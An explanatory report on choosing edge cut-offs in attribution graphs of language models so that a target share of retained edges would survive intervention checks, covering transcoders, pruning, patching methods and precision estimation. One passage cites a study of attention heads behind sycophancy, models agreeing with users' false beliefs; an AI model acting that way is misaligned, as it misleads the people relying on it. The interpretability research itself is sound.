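# Setting edge cut-offs in attribution graphs to reach a target precision from a few validated edges

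## What are attribution edges, and how are their cut-offs set today?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how parts of a neural network influence one another as the network processes an input. The nodes represent parts of the network, and the edges represent possible influences of one part on another. Each edge has an edge score, which estimates how strong that influence is. Even a short input can produce millions of edges, so researchers choose a cut-off and drop every edge whose score falls below it. They then read the graph of retained edges and base their explanations on it.

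Some retained edges are wrong, because when a researcher changes the source in the real network, the target barely moves or moves in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Each test takes at least one extra run of the network and some careful setup, so a researcher with thousands of edges may test only a few dozen. The practical problem is to set the cut-off so that a chosen share of the retained edges, say 90%, would pass if the researcher tested them all.

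### Components, features and transcoders

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. All components read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. A component can therefore influence any component in a later layer, so there are many possible edges. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) worked with 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards.

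Heads and MLPs are coarse units. Neurons are finer, but a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. Researchers get around this by training an auxiliary network, a transcoder, to imitate an MLP in more readable units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, give the general form. The transcoder takes the MLP's input $h$ and predicts its output $h'$:

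$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $z$ has far more entries than $h$, often 32 times as many or more, and the transcoder's design or training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the small model Gemma-2-2B. When the model is given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas become active first, followed by features that push the model to say "Austin". The rest of this report is about whether edges like the one from a Texas feature to a say-Austin feature are real.

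The attribution graphs in use today come from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who built them for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each graph covers one prompt and has four types of node: active features, prompt tokens, candidate next tokens, and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

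### Two ways to score an edge

Ameisen and colleagues score an edge by its direct linear effect. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values the network gave them on the prompt, and once those are frozen, what one feature passes directly to another is a linear function. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ the score is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

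Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt. The decoder vector $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, the matrix $J$ maps this output through the frozen network to the target's layer and token position, and the encoder vector $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target reads. In an invented example, a source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an edge score of 0.6, so switching the source off while holding everything else fixed lowers the target's input by 0.6. The scores on all edges into a feature add up to its total input.

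That number is exact for the frozen stand-in, with no sampling noise, but the original network may not behave like the stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues add error terms so that the stand-in's outputs match the original's exactly on the prompt, but they point out that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. The two networks can still diverge when perturbed, so the researchers test their graphs with interventions.

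The other score in wide use starts from an experiment called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and sees how much the output changes. Conmy and colleagues illustrate the set-up with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts give the model no reason to rule out any two-digit ending. If $L$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, the effect of an edge $e$ is

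$$\left|\,L(x_{clean} \mid do(e = e_{corr})) - L(x_{clean})\,\right|$$

where the *do* marks a value that the researcher forces on the network. Each edge needs its own run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the experiment with an estimate from the gradient, that is, from the slope of $L$ at the clean activation:

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}$$

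Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every edge at once. The method, called edge attribution patching, averages the number over many pairs of prompts and uses the absolute value of the average as the edge score.

A direct-effect score predicts a change in the target feature, whereas an attribution-patching score predicts a change in the model's final output when corrupted information flows along the edge. Direct-effect scores fail where the stand-in misrepresents the network. Attribution-patching scores fail where the true effect is nonlinear, because the gradient assumes a linear one. Choosing a cut-off is the same kind of problem for both scores.

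### How Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph

The pruning algorithm computes a second number for each edge, which reflects how much the edge matters for the output, and applies the cut-off to that number instead of sorting edges by the raw score $A_{s\to t}$.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide by the sum over all edges into the same target. Each number is now the share of a target's input that comes from one source. If three sources feed a target with weights 6, −3 and 1 (invented figures), the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
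2. Add up influence over all paths. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the entries of $A^2$ cover paths of two steps, those of $A^3$ paths of three, and so on. The sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$ equals $(I-A)^{-1} - I$, so one matrix inversion does the job.
3. Compute each node's influence on the candidate next tokens, weighting each token by its probability.
4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top until they account for 80% of the total.
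5. On the smaller graph, recompute the shares and influences. Give each edge its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's own influence on the output. Sort the edges by this product and keep them from the top until they account for 98% of the total.

If the source with share 0.6 feeds a target whose influence on the output is 0.5, that edge gets a score of 0.3. Dividing by the target's total input in step 1 removes the scale, which matters for testing. Weights of 0.006, −0.003 and 0.001 produce the same shares as 6, −3 and 1, so an edge with a tiny weight can rank high if the target's other inputs are even weaker. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, but a test can still get it from the raw weight.

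These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary". They set both by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for people to interpret.

Later work has mostly kept this approach and changed the percentages. The circuit-tracer library lets users choose both, and the example in its paper uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways to get a sparse graph, pruning it or training a sparser transcoder. They recommend training transcoders five to ten times less sparse than the final graph should be and getting the remaining sparsity from pruning, so the final graph depends a good deal on the pruning threshold.

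*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice matters. Parekh pruned the same graphs under several settings and compared the results. With three nested settings, only 2.5% of the edges that survived at least one setting survived all three. With nine settings that combined loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds and the reverse, two pruned graphs of Gemma-2-2B shared on average a third of their combined edges. Parekh picked those nine to be diverse, so ordinary users' graphs probably differ less, but a published graph clearly depends heavily on two percentages that were set without any derivation.

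### Fixed effects and faithful circuits

Conmy and colleagues set their cut-off on measured effects. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each edge it removes the edge from the current subgraph $H$, runs the network with corrupted activations in place of everything removed so far, and measures how far the output probabilities have drifted from those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The edge goes for good if

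$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher picks.

ACDC therefore tests every edge it keeps with a kind of intervention, whereas an edge kept for its attribution score has not been tested this way. However, ACDC intervenes on a network from which it has already removed other edges, and it measures the effect on the output, not on the edge's target. In one of the paper's cases, the order in which the algorithm visited the edges changed the result. The threshold $\tau$ sets a minimum effect size and does not indicate how often an edge that clears it would fail a separate test.

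Another common practice is to add edges until the resulting circuit, meaning the subgraph that supposedly carries out a task, reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe it as the general rule: rank the edges by score and take the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts. Their faithfulness measure is

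$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for a counterfactual one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component of the circuit disabled. Faithfulness is a property of the whole set, and an edge that contributes nothing can ride along without lowering it.

### Why these rules leave the error rate unknown

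A researcher can apply the 98% rule without knowing whether any edge is real. If the edge scores were shuffled at random, the rule would still return a set holding 98% of the total score, but that set would contain no more real edges than a random draw. The edges the rule keeps can therefore be nearly all real or mostly false. Lowering the cut-off from 98% to 95% makes the graph smaller and probably raises the share of edges that are real, but by an unknown amount.

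Circuit researchers also measure errors by comparing an algorithm's edges with a circuit that people have already traced by hand. On the task with the years, all 68 edges that ACDC selected in GPT-2 Small had been found by hand in earlier work, so by this measure it kept no wrong edges. But the comparison requires a finished circuit, which a researcher exploring a new behaviour doesn't have. Syed and colleagues add that the hand-traced circuits are themselves imperfect.

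Conmy and colleagues vary $\tau$ and plot the true-positive rate (the share of real edges found) against the false-positive rate (the share of false edges kept). This is the usual way to summarize such comparisons, but it is easy to misread because a low false-positive rate does not guarantee high precision when few edges are real. Suppose that 100 of 32,000 edges were real and an algorithm found them all with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would also keep 319 false edges, so fewer than a quarter of the edges it kept would be real.

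### Precision, and an example graph

The quantity a reader of the graph needs is precision: the share of retained edges that would survive an intervention check if someone checked them all. An intervention check changes the source component in the original network and measures whether the target responds as the edge predicts; how large a response is large enough is a decision the researcher has to make beforehand. An edge that survives is confirmed, one that fails is refuted, and all others are unchecked. For a cut-off $t$,

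$$\text{precision}(t) = \frac{\text{edges with score} \ge t \text{ that would survive}}{\text{edges with score} \ge t}$$

Recall is the share the cut-off keeps of all edges that would survive the check. The base rate is the share of all scored edges that would survive, so it equals the precision of keeping every scored edge.

This report uses an invented graph with 2,000 scored edges, called the example graph, to show how these quantities change with the cut-off. The five cut-offs keep the 100, 200, 400, 800 and 2,000 highest-scoring edges.

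| Retained edges | Would survive a check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 98 | 98% | 16% |
| Top 200 | 190 | 95% | 31% |
| Top 400 | 340 | 85% | 55% |
| Top 800 | 520 | 65% | 84% |
| All 2,000 | 620 | 31% | 100% |

Precision falls as the cut-off loosens because higher-scoring edges in this graph are more likely to be real. Precision is an average over all retained edges, and the edges near the cut-off are worse than that average. Going from 200 edges to 400 adds 150 real edges and 50 false ones, so only 75% of the added edges are real, although precision across all 400 is 85%.

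A researcher who wants a target precision of 90% should keep the top 200 edges, because that is the loosest cut-off that meets the target. The top 100 would also meet it but would leave out 92 real edges. The choice is trivial with the table, but in practice the researcher has the scores without the second column, which would take 2,000 checks to fill in. The researcher can instead set the cut-off using a validated set, which is a few dozen edges they have checked.

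A small sample can mislead, so the precision target needs a confidence level. If 1,000 researchers each drew their own random sample of edges from the example graph, checked them and applied a procedure that works at 95% confidence, no more than about 50 would end up with a cut-off whose true precision is below 90%. A researcher whose sample is too small to justify any cut-off gets none, which does not count as a failure. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that any particular edge is real. The task is to use the few dozen checks to find the loosest cut-off with at least 90% precision, at 95% confidence.

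### Has anyone done this for an attribution graph?

As of early December 2026, apparently nobody has published a procedure for setting edge cut-offs in attribution graphs to reach a target precision from a few validated edges. Statisticians and database researchers have worked on the same problem for other kinds of scored items, and anyone who wants a precision guarantee for a graph has to adapt their methods to graphs.

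Parekh's *CIRCUS* comes closest to this subject. It gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of pruning settings under which the edge survives, and keeps the edges that survive them all. This makes the choice of edges less arbitrary, but Parekh states that the score gives no formal guarantee on false discoveries. An edge can be stable because every setting shares the same mistake about the network. In one of the paper's analyses, the rank correlation between stability and an approximate measure of the effect of removing an edge was only 0.29.

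Some papers do control an error rate, but they define error differently. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* combines a single global edge threshold with a statistical test that limits family-wise error, the chance of letting in even one false edge. The test compares edges with a null hypothesis and is not calibrated on a set of checked edges. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores connections from the model's weights alone and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for limiting the false discovery rate. That rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings, so it is closely related to one minus precision. But Wang counts a finding as false when the weights of a pair of components line up no better than chance. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires a response to an intervention,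 because between 70% and 89% of pairs of attention heads are oriented far from chance, some strongly coupled and others coupled much less than chance would predict. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, limit the same rate for claims about how a model behaves, not for edges.

Other work on circuits uses the word "guarantee" in still other senses. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays stable when someone edits the dataset used to find it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that circuits are robust to changes in the input or the patched values, and minimal in a defined sense. A circuit could have any of these properties without our knowing what share of its edges would survive a check.

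The kind of data that the missing procedure needs already exists. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports interventions on the 40 highest-weighted cross-layer edges in each graph, over 300 held-out conversations, and compares the measured responses with the edge weights. The signs almost always agree. The paper reports how well weights and responses correlate but does not derive a cut-off from them. Doing so would have been hard with those 40 edges, because they all come from the top of the ranking, where precision is likely to be highest, and don't show where it drops below 90%.

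## What does it mean for an edge to survive an intervention check?

An intervention produces a number, such as a drop of 0.4 in the target's input, but calculating precision requires a pass or fail for each edge. The researcher decides which intervention to make and which responses count as a pass. Two researchers who decide differently can get opposite answers for the same edge in the same network, even if neither makes a mistake. A precision of 90% therefore means little unless the researcher states which check was used.

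*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are an "x". It was compiled from a short program instead of trained, so the function of every edge is known. The model uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for the position of each token. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys this information, so the edge survives that check. It fails if the value is instead replaced with the one from another input, because positions are the same in every input and nothing changes.

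This mismatch had already distorted a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues listed as correct the edges that matter in this model when a researcher replaces activations with zeros, but the algorithms they scored against that list used values from other inputs instead. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

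### The choices behind a yes or no

Researchers replace the source's activation with zero, its average over many prompts, its value on another prompt (resampling), or a multiple of its own value. Using zero is simple but can push the network into states it never reaches on real text. Averages and resampled values keep the network closer to its normal states, and they preserve any information that is the same on every prompt.

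Interventions on features often multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in image generators, defines an intervention this way. A factor below 1 suppresses the feature, a factor above 1 amplifies it, and a negative factor inverts its contribution. Ameisen and colleagues often multiply by −1. For an edge with a score of 0.6, that should lower the target's input by 1.2, twice as much as setting the source to zero.

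Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for a well-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The original study replaced attention heads outside the circuit with average values at selected token positions, and reported that the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Resampled values tended to give lower scores than averages, and intervening at every token position also lowered the scores. These scores are for a whole circuit, but checking single edges requires the same choices. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all made them differently.

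An intervention check can measure either the direct or the total effect of a source on its target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines an edge's weight as the direct effect, "unmediated by other nodes". Changing the source feature and letting the network run gives the total effect, which also includes effects that pass through other nodes. Suppose a source raises its target by 0.6 directly but also excites a third feature that lowers the target by 0.8. A check of the direct effect would confirm the edge, but a check of the total effect would refute it because the target ends up 0.2 lower when the source is active.

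The researcher must also decide whether to let attention patterns change. Ameisen and colleagues freeze them in their experiments, as they do when building the graph. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) let attention respond to the intervention, which makes the test harder to pass.

The check must also define what response in the target counts as a pass. Requiring only the right sign is lenient, since an effect with a random sign would pass half the time. Requiring a minimum effect size is stricter, but how it affects each edge depends on the unit. If the minimum is a change of 0.1 in the target's input, every edge with a tiny raw weight would fail, even those that pruning ranks near the top. A minimum of half the predicted change would test edges with tiny weights fairly.

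Finally, a check can use one prompt or average over many. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit's scores for the middle half of prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, so an edge can pass on average but fail on many of the individual prompts.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Interventions on cross-layer transcoders are more complicated because one feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that changing the feature's contribution at each layer as the network runs risks counting the effect twice. If the researcher changes what the feature writes at layer 2, the MLP at layer 3 may already respond to that change, and the researcher then changes the feature's contribution at layer 3 as well.

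Their main method, constrained patching, avoids this:

1. Run the network on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. At each layer in the range, adjust the recorded MLP output by the change in the source feature's contribution.
3. Run the network again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these adjusted values. MLPs after the range compute their outputs as usual.

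Nothing inside the range can react to the intervention, so each layer gets the change exactly once. But this also removes any reaction the original network would have had inside the range.

In iterative patching, the researcher recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so a change at layer 1 can alter features at layer 2, which can then alter features at layer 3. This captures indirect effects, but it computes them with the transcoder's features instead of the original MLPs, and errors can cascade through the repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for validating edges because it limits indirect effects.

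### Checks that an edge can hardly fail

Constrained patching can make a check pass by construction. Suppose the range runs from the source's layer up to the target's, and the researcher freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors. The only thing that can then change the target's input is the source's own contribution, which travels through fixed linear weights. If the researcher multiplies the source's activation by $M$, the target's input changes by

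$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\,w_{s\to t} = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t}$$

The result is the edge score times a number the researcher chose, regardless of how the original MLPs would have reacted. The experiment therefore uses an extra run to recompute the edge score.

Ameisen and colleagues write that direct interactions between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when they freeze attention, and guaranteed to be confirmed when the intervention ends at the target's encoder layer. If the intervention ends at an earlier layer, the MLPs in between can change their outputs in response and might cancel the effect, but the direct contribution still pushes the target in the predicted direction.

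A precision estimate from such a check approaches 100% at every cut-off. In the example graph, all 2,000 edges would pass, so the base rate would appear to be 100% instead of 31%, and the loosest cut-off that meets a 90% target would keep every edge. Requiring a minimum effect size doesn't help. With $M = 0$ and a required change of at least 0.1, an edge passes exactly when its raw score is at least 0.1 in absolute value, so the check is another cut-off on the scores.

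According to Ameisen and colleagues, these experiments test the later steps in a chain. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Inhibiting A automatically lowers B, but whether C and the word then respond depends on the original network. A near-perfect pass rate on edges like the one from A to B doesn't show whether these later effects occur.

A check on a single edge reveals something about the original network only if part of the network between the source and the target can respond to the intervention. With cross-layer features, this conflicts with testing the whole edge. An edge from layer 1 to layer 10 sums what the source writes at nine layers. If the intervention covers layers 1 to 3, the later MLPs can respond, but only three of the nine contributions have been changed. If it covers all nine, the edge passes by construction. In one evaluation,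 Ameisen and colleagues used a range from the source's layer to two layers later and called the choice arbitrary. Per-layer transcoders avoid the conflict because each feature writes to a single layer, so everything after that layer can respond.

Part of the agreement can come from the test itself, even without any freezing. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports a near-perfect match of signs after testing each edge by adding a small fixed vector along the source's direction. The edge weight comes from the gradient, which is the network's response to a very small push of this kind, so calculus predicts part of the agreement for any smooth function. The match doesn't show what would happen if the researcher removed the source altogether.

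### False passes and false failures

A check that an edge could fail can still pass a false edge, for example if the researcher tries several versions of the intervention and reports the best. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically sweep over the layers of the intervention and use the ones with the largest effect. That is reasonable when the aim is to see what a feature can do, but it makes a pass rate hard to interpret. If a false edge has a 5% chance of passing at any one setting and the researcher tries ten independent settings, its chance of passing at least once is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Overlapping layer ranges are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, though probably still well above 5%.

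Large steering factors can also cause false passes, because a large enough change disturbs almost everything downstream. Birardi and Paulo took prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked the model's answer. They then did the same with random features. The random sets made the original answer disappear in 74% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of question, so a check that only requires the original answer to disappear would pass most of them. On three of the four question types, the random sets removed the original answer more often than the features chosen for their meaning did, but they produced the intended new answer in fewer than 5% of cases.

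Weak interventions cause the opposite error, making true edges fail the check. On a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found that multiplying a feature for saying "A" as the second letter by −1 hardly affected the output, while multiplying it by −5 did. They attributed this partly to there being only one such feature, compared with six for saying "D" as the first letter. A researcher who sees no effect therefore has some reason to try a stronger intervention, although this also lets more false edges through.

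Redundancy can hide a real effect at any reasonable intervention strength. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages had a clear effect in a model with 7 billion parameters but did not show that the heads were necessary in one with 70 billion. Yet in the larger model, copying the heads' normal activations into a corrupted run restored the behaviour, while copying random heads with equally large outputs restored almost nothing. Pandey attributes this to other components that can do the same job. A single edge's effect can be hidden in a similar way if inactive features switch on and compensate for the missing source.

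An inactive source can't pass a removal test either, because there is nothing to remove. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, in a toy model with known features. For some features, removing the matching autoencoder unit had exactly zero effect because the unit never fired, although adding activity along its direction had a strong and specific effect. Every source in an attribution graph is active on the graph's own prompt, so this mainly matters when the researcher runs the check on other prompts. A target below its activation threshold causes a similar problem, since its activation stays at zero even if its input changes a lot. The researcher can solve this by measuring the target's input instead of its activation.

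### Matched random edges

To estimate how often a check passes by chance, a researcher can run it on edges that should fail. For each edge in the sample, the researcher picks a control source that is active at the same layer and token position as the real source and writes about as strongly, but has an edge score near zero for the same target. The researcher then applies the same intervention to the control, which passes if the target responds with the sign and size predicted for the real edge. The share of controls that pass estimates the false-pass rate.

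The matching matters because a control source that writes weakly would make any check look strict. Birardi and Paulo gave each random set the same number of features as the real one, spread over the same layers, and drew those features from outside the groups related to the question. Pandey matched random heads by output size.

Any search for better settings on the real edges must also be run on the control edges. When Birardi and Paulo searched over steering strengths for questions about company founders, the success rate of the random sets rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. A researcher who ran the search only on the real sets would have credited all of their improvement to the features.

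False-pass rates don't transfer well between types of prompt. Birardi and Paulo tried a criterion that counted a swap as a success if the new answer's score ever rose above its normal level. Among state-capital swaps in which both answers' scores had first fallen, the chosen features met the criterion 92% of the time and random features 29%. For book-author questions under the same condition, the figures were 92% and 89%, so the criterion hardly distinguished chosen features from random ones.

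### Correcting for an imperfect check

If precision means the share of edges that would survive a given check, that check classifies every edge correctly by definition. The correction in this section is for researchers who define precision by a thorough check, perhaps one with several intervention strengths and unfrozen attention, but can run only a simpler check on most edges. An edge is real if it would survive the thorough check. The sensitivity $s$ of the simpler check is the share of real edges that pass it, and its false-pass rate $f$ is the share of the other edges that pass it.

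Let $p$ be the precision of the retained edges. A share $p$ of them is real and passes at rate $s$, and a share $1-p$ is false and passes at rate $f$. The observed pass rate $q$ is therefore

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

as long as $s$ is larger than $f$. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

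Of the top 400 edges in the example graph, 340 are real. Suppose the quick check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-pass rate of 75%. Then 323 of the real edges and 45 of the 60 false ones pass. The observed pass rate is 368 out of 400, or 92%, which seems to meet a 90% target. Correcting for the check's error rates gives $(0.92 - 0.75)/(0.95 - 0.75) = 0.85$, which is the true precision.

The correction works here because the example gives every rate exactly. With a denominator of 0.20, an error of two percentage points in the observed pass rate moves the corrected precision by ten points, and a pass rate estimated from a few dozen checks will usually be off by more than two. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the same error would move the corrected precision by only about two points. Using a strict check is therefore much better than correcting a lenient one afterwards.

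Sensitivity is harder to estimate than the false-pass rate, because the researcher needs edges already known to be real. The researcher can run both checks on a small sample or assume a sensitivity of 100%. That assumption gives the lowest precision consistent with the other two numbers, which is 68% in this example. Some control edges may also turn out to be real, which makes the estimated false-pass rate too high. Both errors lead the researcher to underestimate precision. A more serious problem is that the formula uses one value of $s$ and one of $f$ for all retained edges. If weak edges are harder to confirm than strong ones, the rates depend on the cut-off, and the researcher needs to estimate them separately for strong and weak edges.

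### A specification to write down first

The researcher should write down all of these choices before testing any edge, since it's easy to justify a stronger intervention after an edge has failed. Mazur and colleagues took this kind of precaution when people judged generated images. The annotators answered one question from a set of answers fixed in advance, and didn't know which image came from the intervention.

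The following specification is an invented example for a graph built with per-layer transcoders. Other values could be just as defensible.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Effect | Total effect of the source on the target, by any route |
| Intervention | Set the source's activation to zero at its own token position by subtracting its contribution from the original MLP output |
| Layers | Intervene at the source's layer only; all later MLPs run normally |
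| Attention and normalisation | The network recomputes both |
| Measurement | Change in the target's input, before its activation threshold |
| Pass | The predicted sign and at least half the predicted size |
| Prompt | The one prompt that the graph describes |
| Retries | None; an edge that misses counts as refuted |
| Controls | One matched random edge per checked edge, under the same rules |
| Separate count | Edges into the next layer, where no MLP can react before the target reads its input |

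It makes sense to try these settings on a few edges first to see whether they work at all. If the researcher then changes the specification, the validated set should not include those trial edges.

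## How well do edge scores predict the result of a check?

A cut-off on edge scores can raise precision only if edges with higher scores pass the check more often. Several papers have compared scores with measured effects, and most found a clear but loose relationship whose strength varied a lot between models, tasks and types of component. They mostly report it as a correlation or an average error, and a researcher can't work out from either what precision a cut-off will give.

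### Influence and measured effects in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to switch off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed. For each pair of features, they compared the relative change in the later feature's activation with the influence the graph assigns to the feature they switched off. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

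The 0.72 is for influence, which adds up all the paths from source to target, not for single edges. It is probably also somewhat inflated, because constrained patching nearly forces the direct effects to appear.

A second test measured how far switching off a feature shifted the model's output probabilities. The feature's influence on the output predicted this shift best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This is a good reason to rank by influence when the check measures the output.

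They also perturbed the stand-in and the original network in the same way and compared how their internal states changed. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies compounded over later layers and were worse for the sizes of the changes than for their directions. So if a check lets the network react, an edge that spans ten layers is probably less reliable than an edge with the same score that spans one.

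Mazur and colleagues ran a harder version of the pairwise test on an image generator. In each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They switched off each one at a single position in the original model and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29, giving 870 ordered pairs per graph. They froze nothing, so attention and later layers could change in response. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for the 51 graphs that explain a feature in the model's image stream and 0.55 for the 35 that explain one in its text stream. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

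The Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74. A few very influential pairs dominate this measure, and the graph predicts their effects well. At low and middle influence, pairs with nearly the same influence could differ tenfold or more in their measured effect. This spread matters for cut-offs because they usually fall well below the strongest edges.

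Part of that spread may come from the units. Influence is a share of the target's input, but Mazur and colleagues left the measured changes in each target's own units, so a target with a large total input seems to respond more strongly. Ameisen and colleagues divided by the target's original activation, which should mostly fix this. Building larger graphs with three times the computing budget raised the mean Spearman correlation only from 0.66 to 0.69 on 30 targets.

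### Tests of the strongest edges

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports by far the most interventions on individual edges, with 36,000 tests covering the 40 strongest edges in each graph for three types of sparse autoencoder. In every graph, the edge weight and the measured response had the same sign for at least 95% of the edges tested. Edge weights also correlated substantially with measured responses, but the correlations fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. The paper suggests that longer texts accumulate more of the nonlinear effects that a gradient leaves out.

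The design of the test would keep these correlations from being perfect even in a completely linear network. An edge weight scales with the source's activation, but the intervention always adds a vector of length one. If two sources have the same effect per unit and one is three times as active, its edge weight is three times as large, but both interventions produce the same response.

The larger limitation is that these edges all come from the top of the ranking. In one 14-turn conversation from the same paper, about 110,000 edges remain after pruning with the usual settings, so 40 edges are less than 0.04% of them. In the example graph, a researcher who checked 40 random edges from the top 100 would expect about 39 to pass, and would see almost the same result if precision fell sharply right after rank 100.

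Testing only the strongest edges can also make a score look less predictive than it is. Their scores may be too close together to predict much, so the correlation between score and check result can be weak within the top 40 even if results differ greatly between the top 40 and the rest.

### Why attribution patching errs

The older evidence on attribution-patching scores came mainly from circuits that people had traced by hand. In 2023, Syed and colleagues found that ranking edges by these scores recovered such circuits better than ACDC did, even though ACDC runs an actual intervention for each edge. But this comparison measured how well the scores identified the edges in a few known circuits, not how close each score was to the edge's true effect.

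Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse that error directly. Let $M$ be the output measure, $a$ a component's activation and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it. If $\Delta$ is the true effect and $\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta$ is the gradient estimate, the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$, so for small changes the first term dominates.

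Suppose the activation is a single number, the slope is 2, the second derivative is −3 and the activation changes by 0.5. Attribution patching predicts an effect of $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. The second-order term is $\tfrac12 \times (-3) \times 0.5^2 = -0.375$, so the true effect is 0.625 if the higher-order terms are zero.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

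$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the invented example it is 0.375. A value far below 1 means that the estimate is probably close, while a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate and could change its sign. The researcher can compute it with a second backward pass, without any patching.

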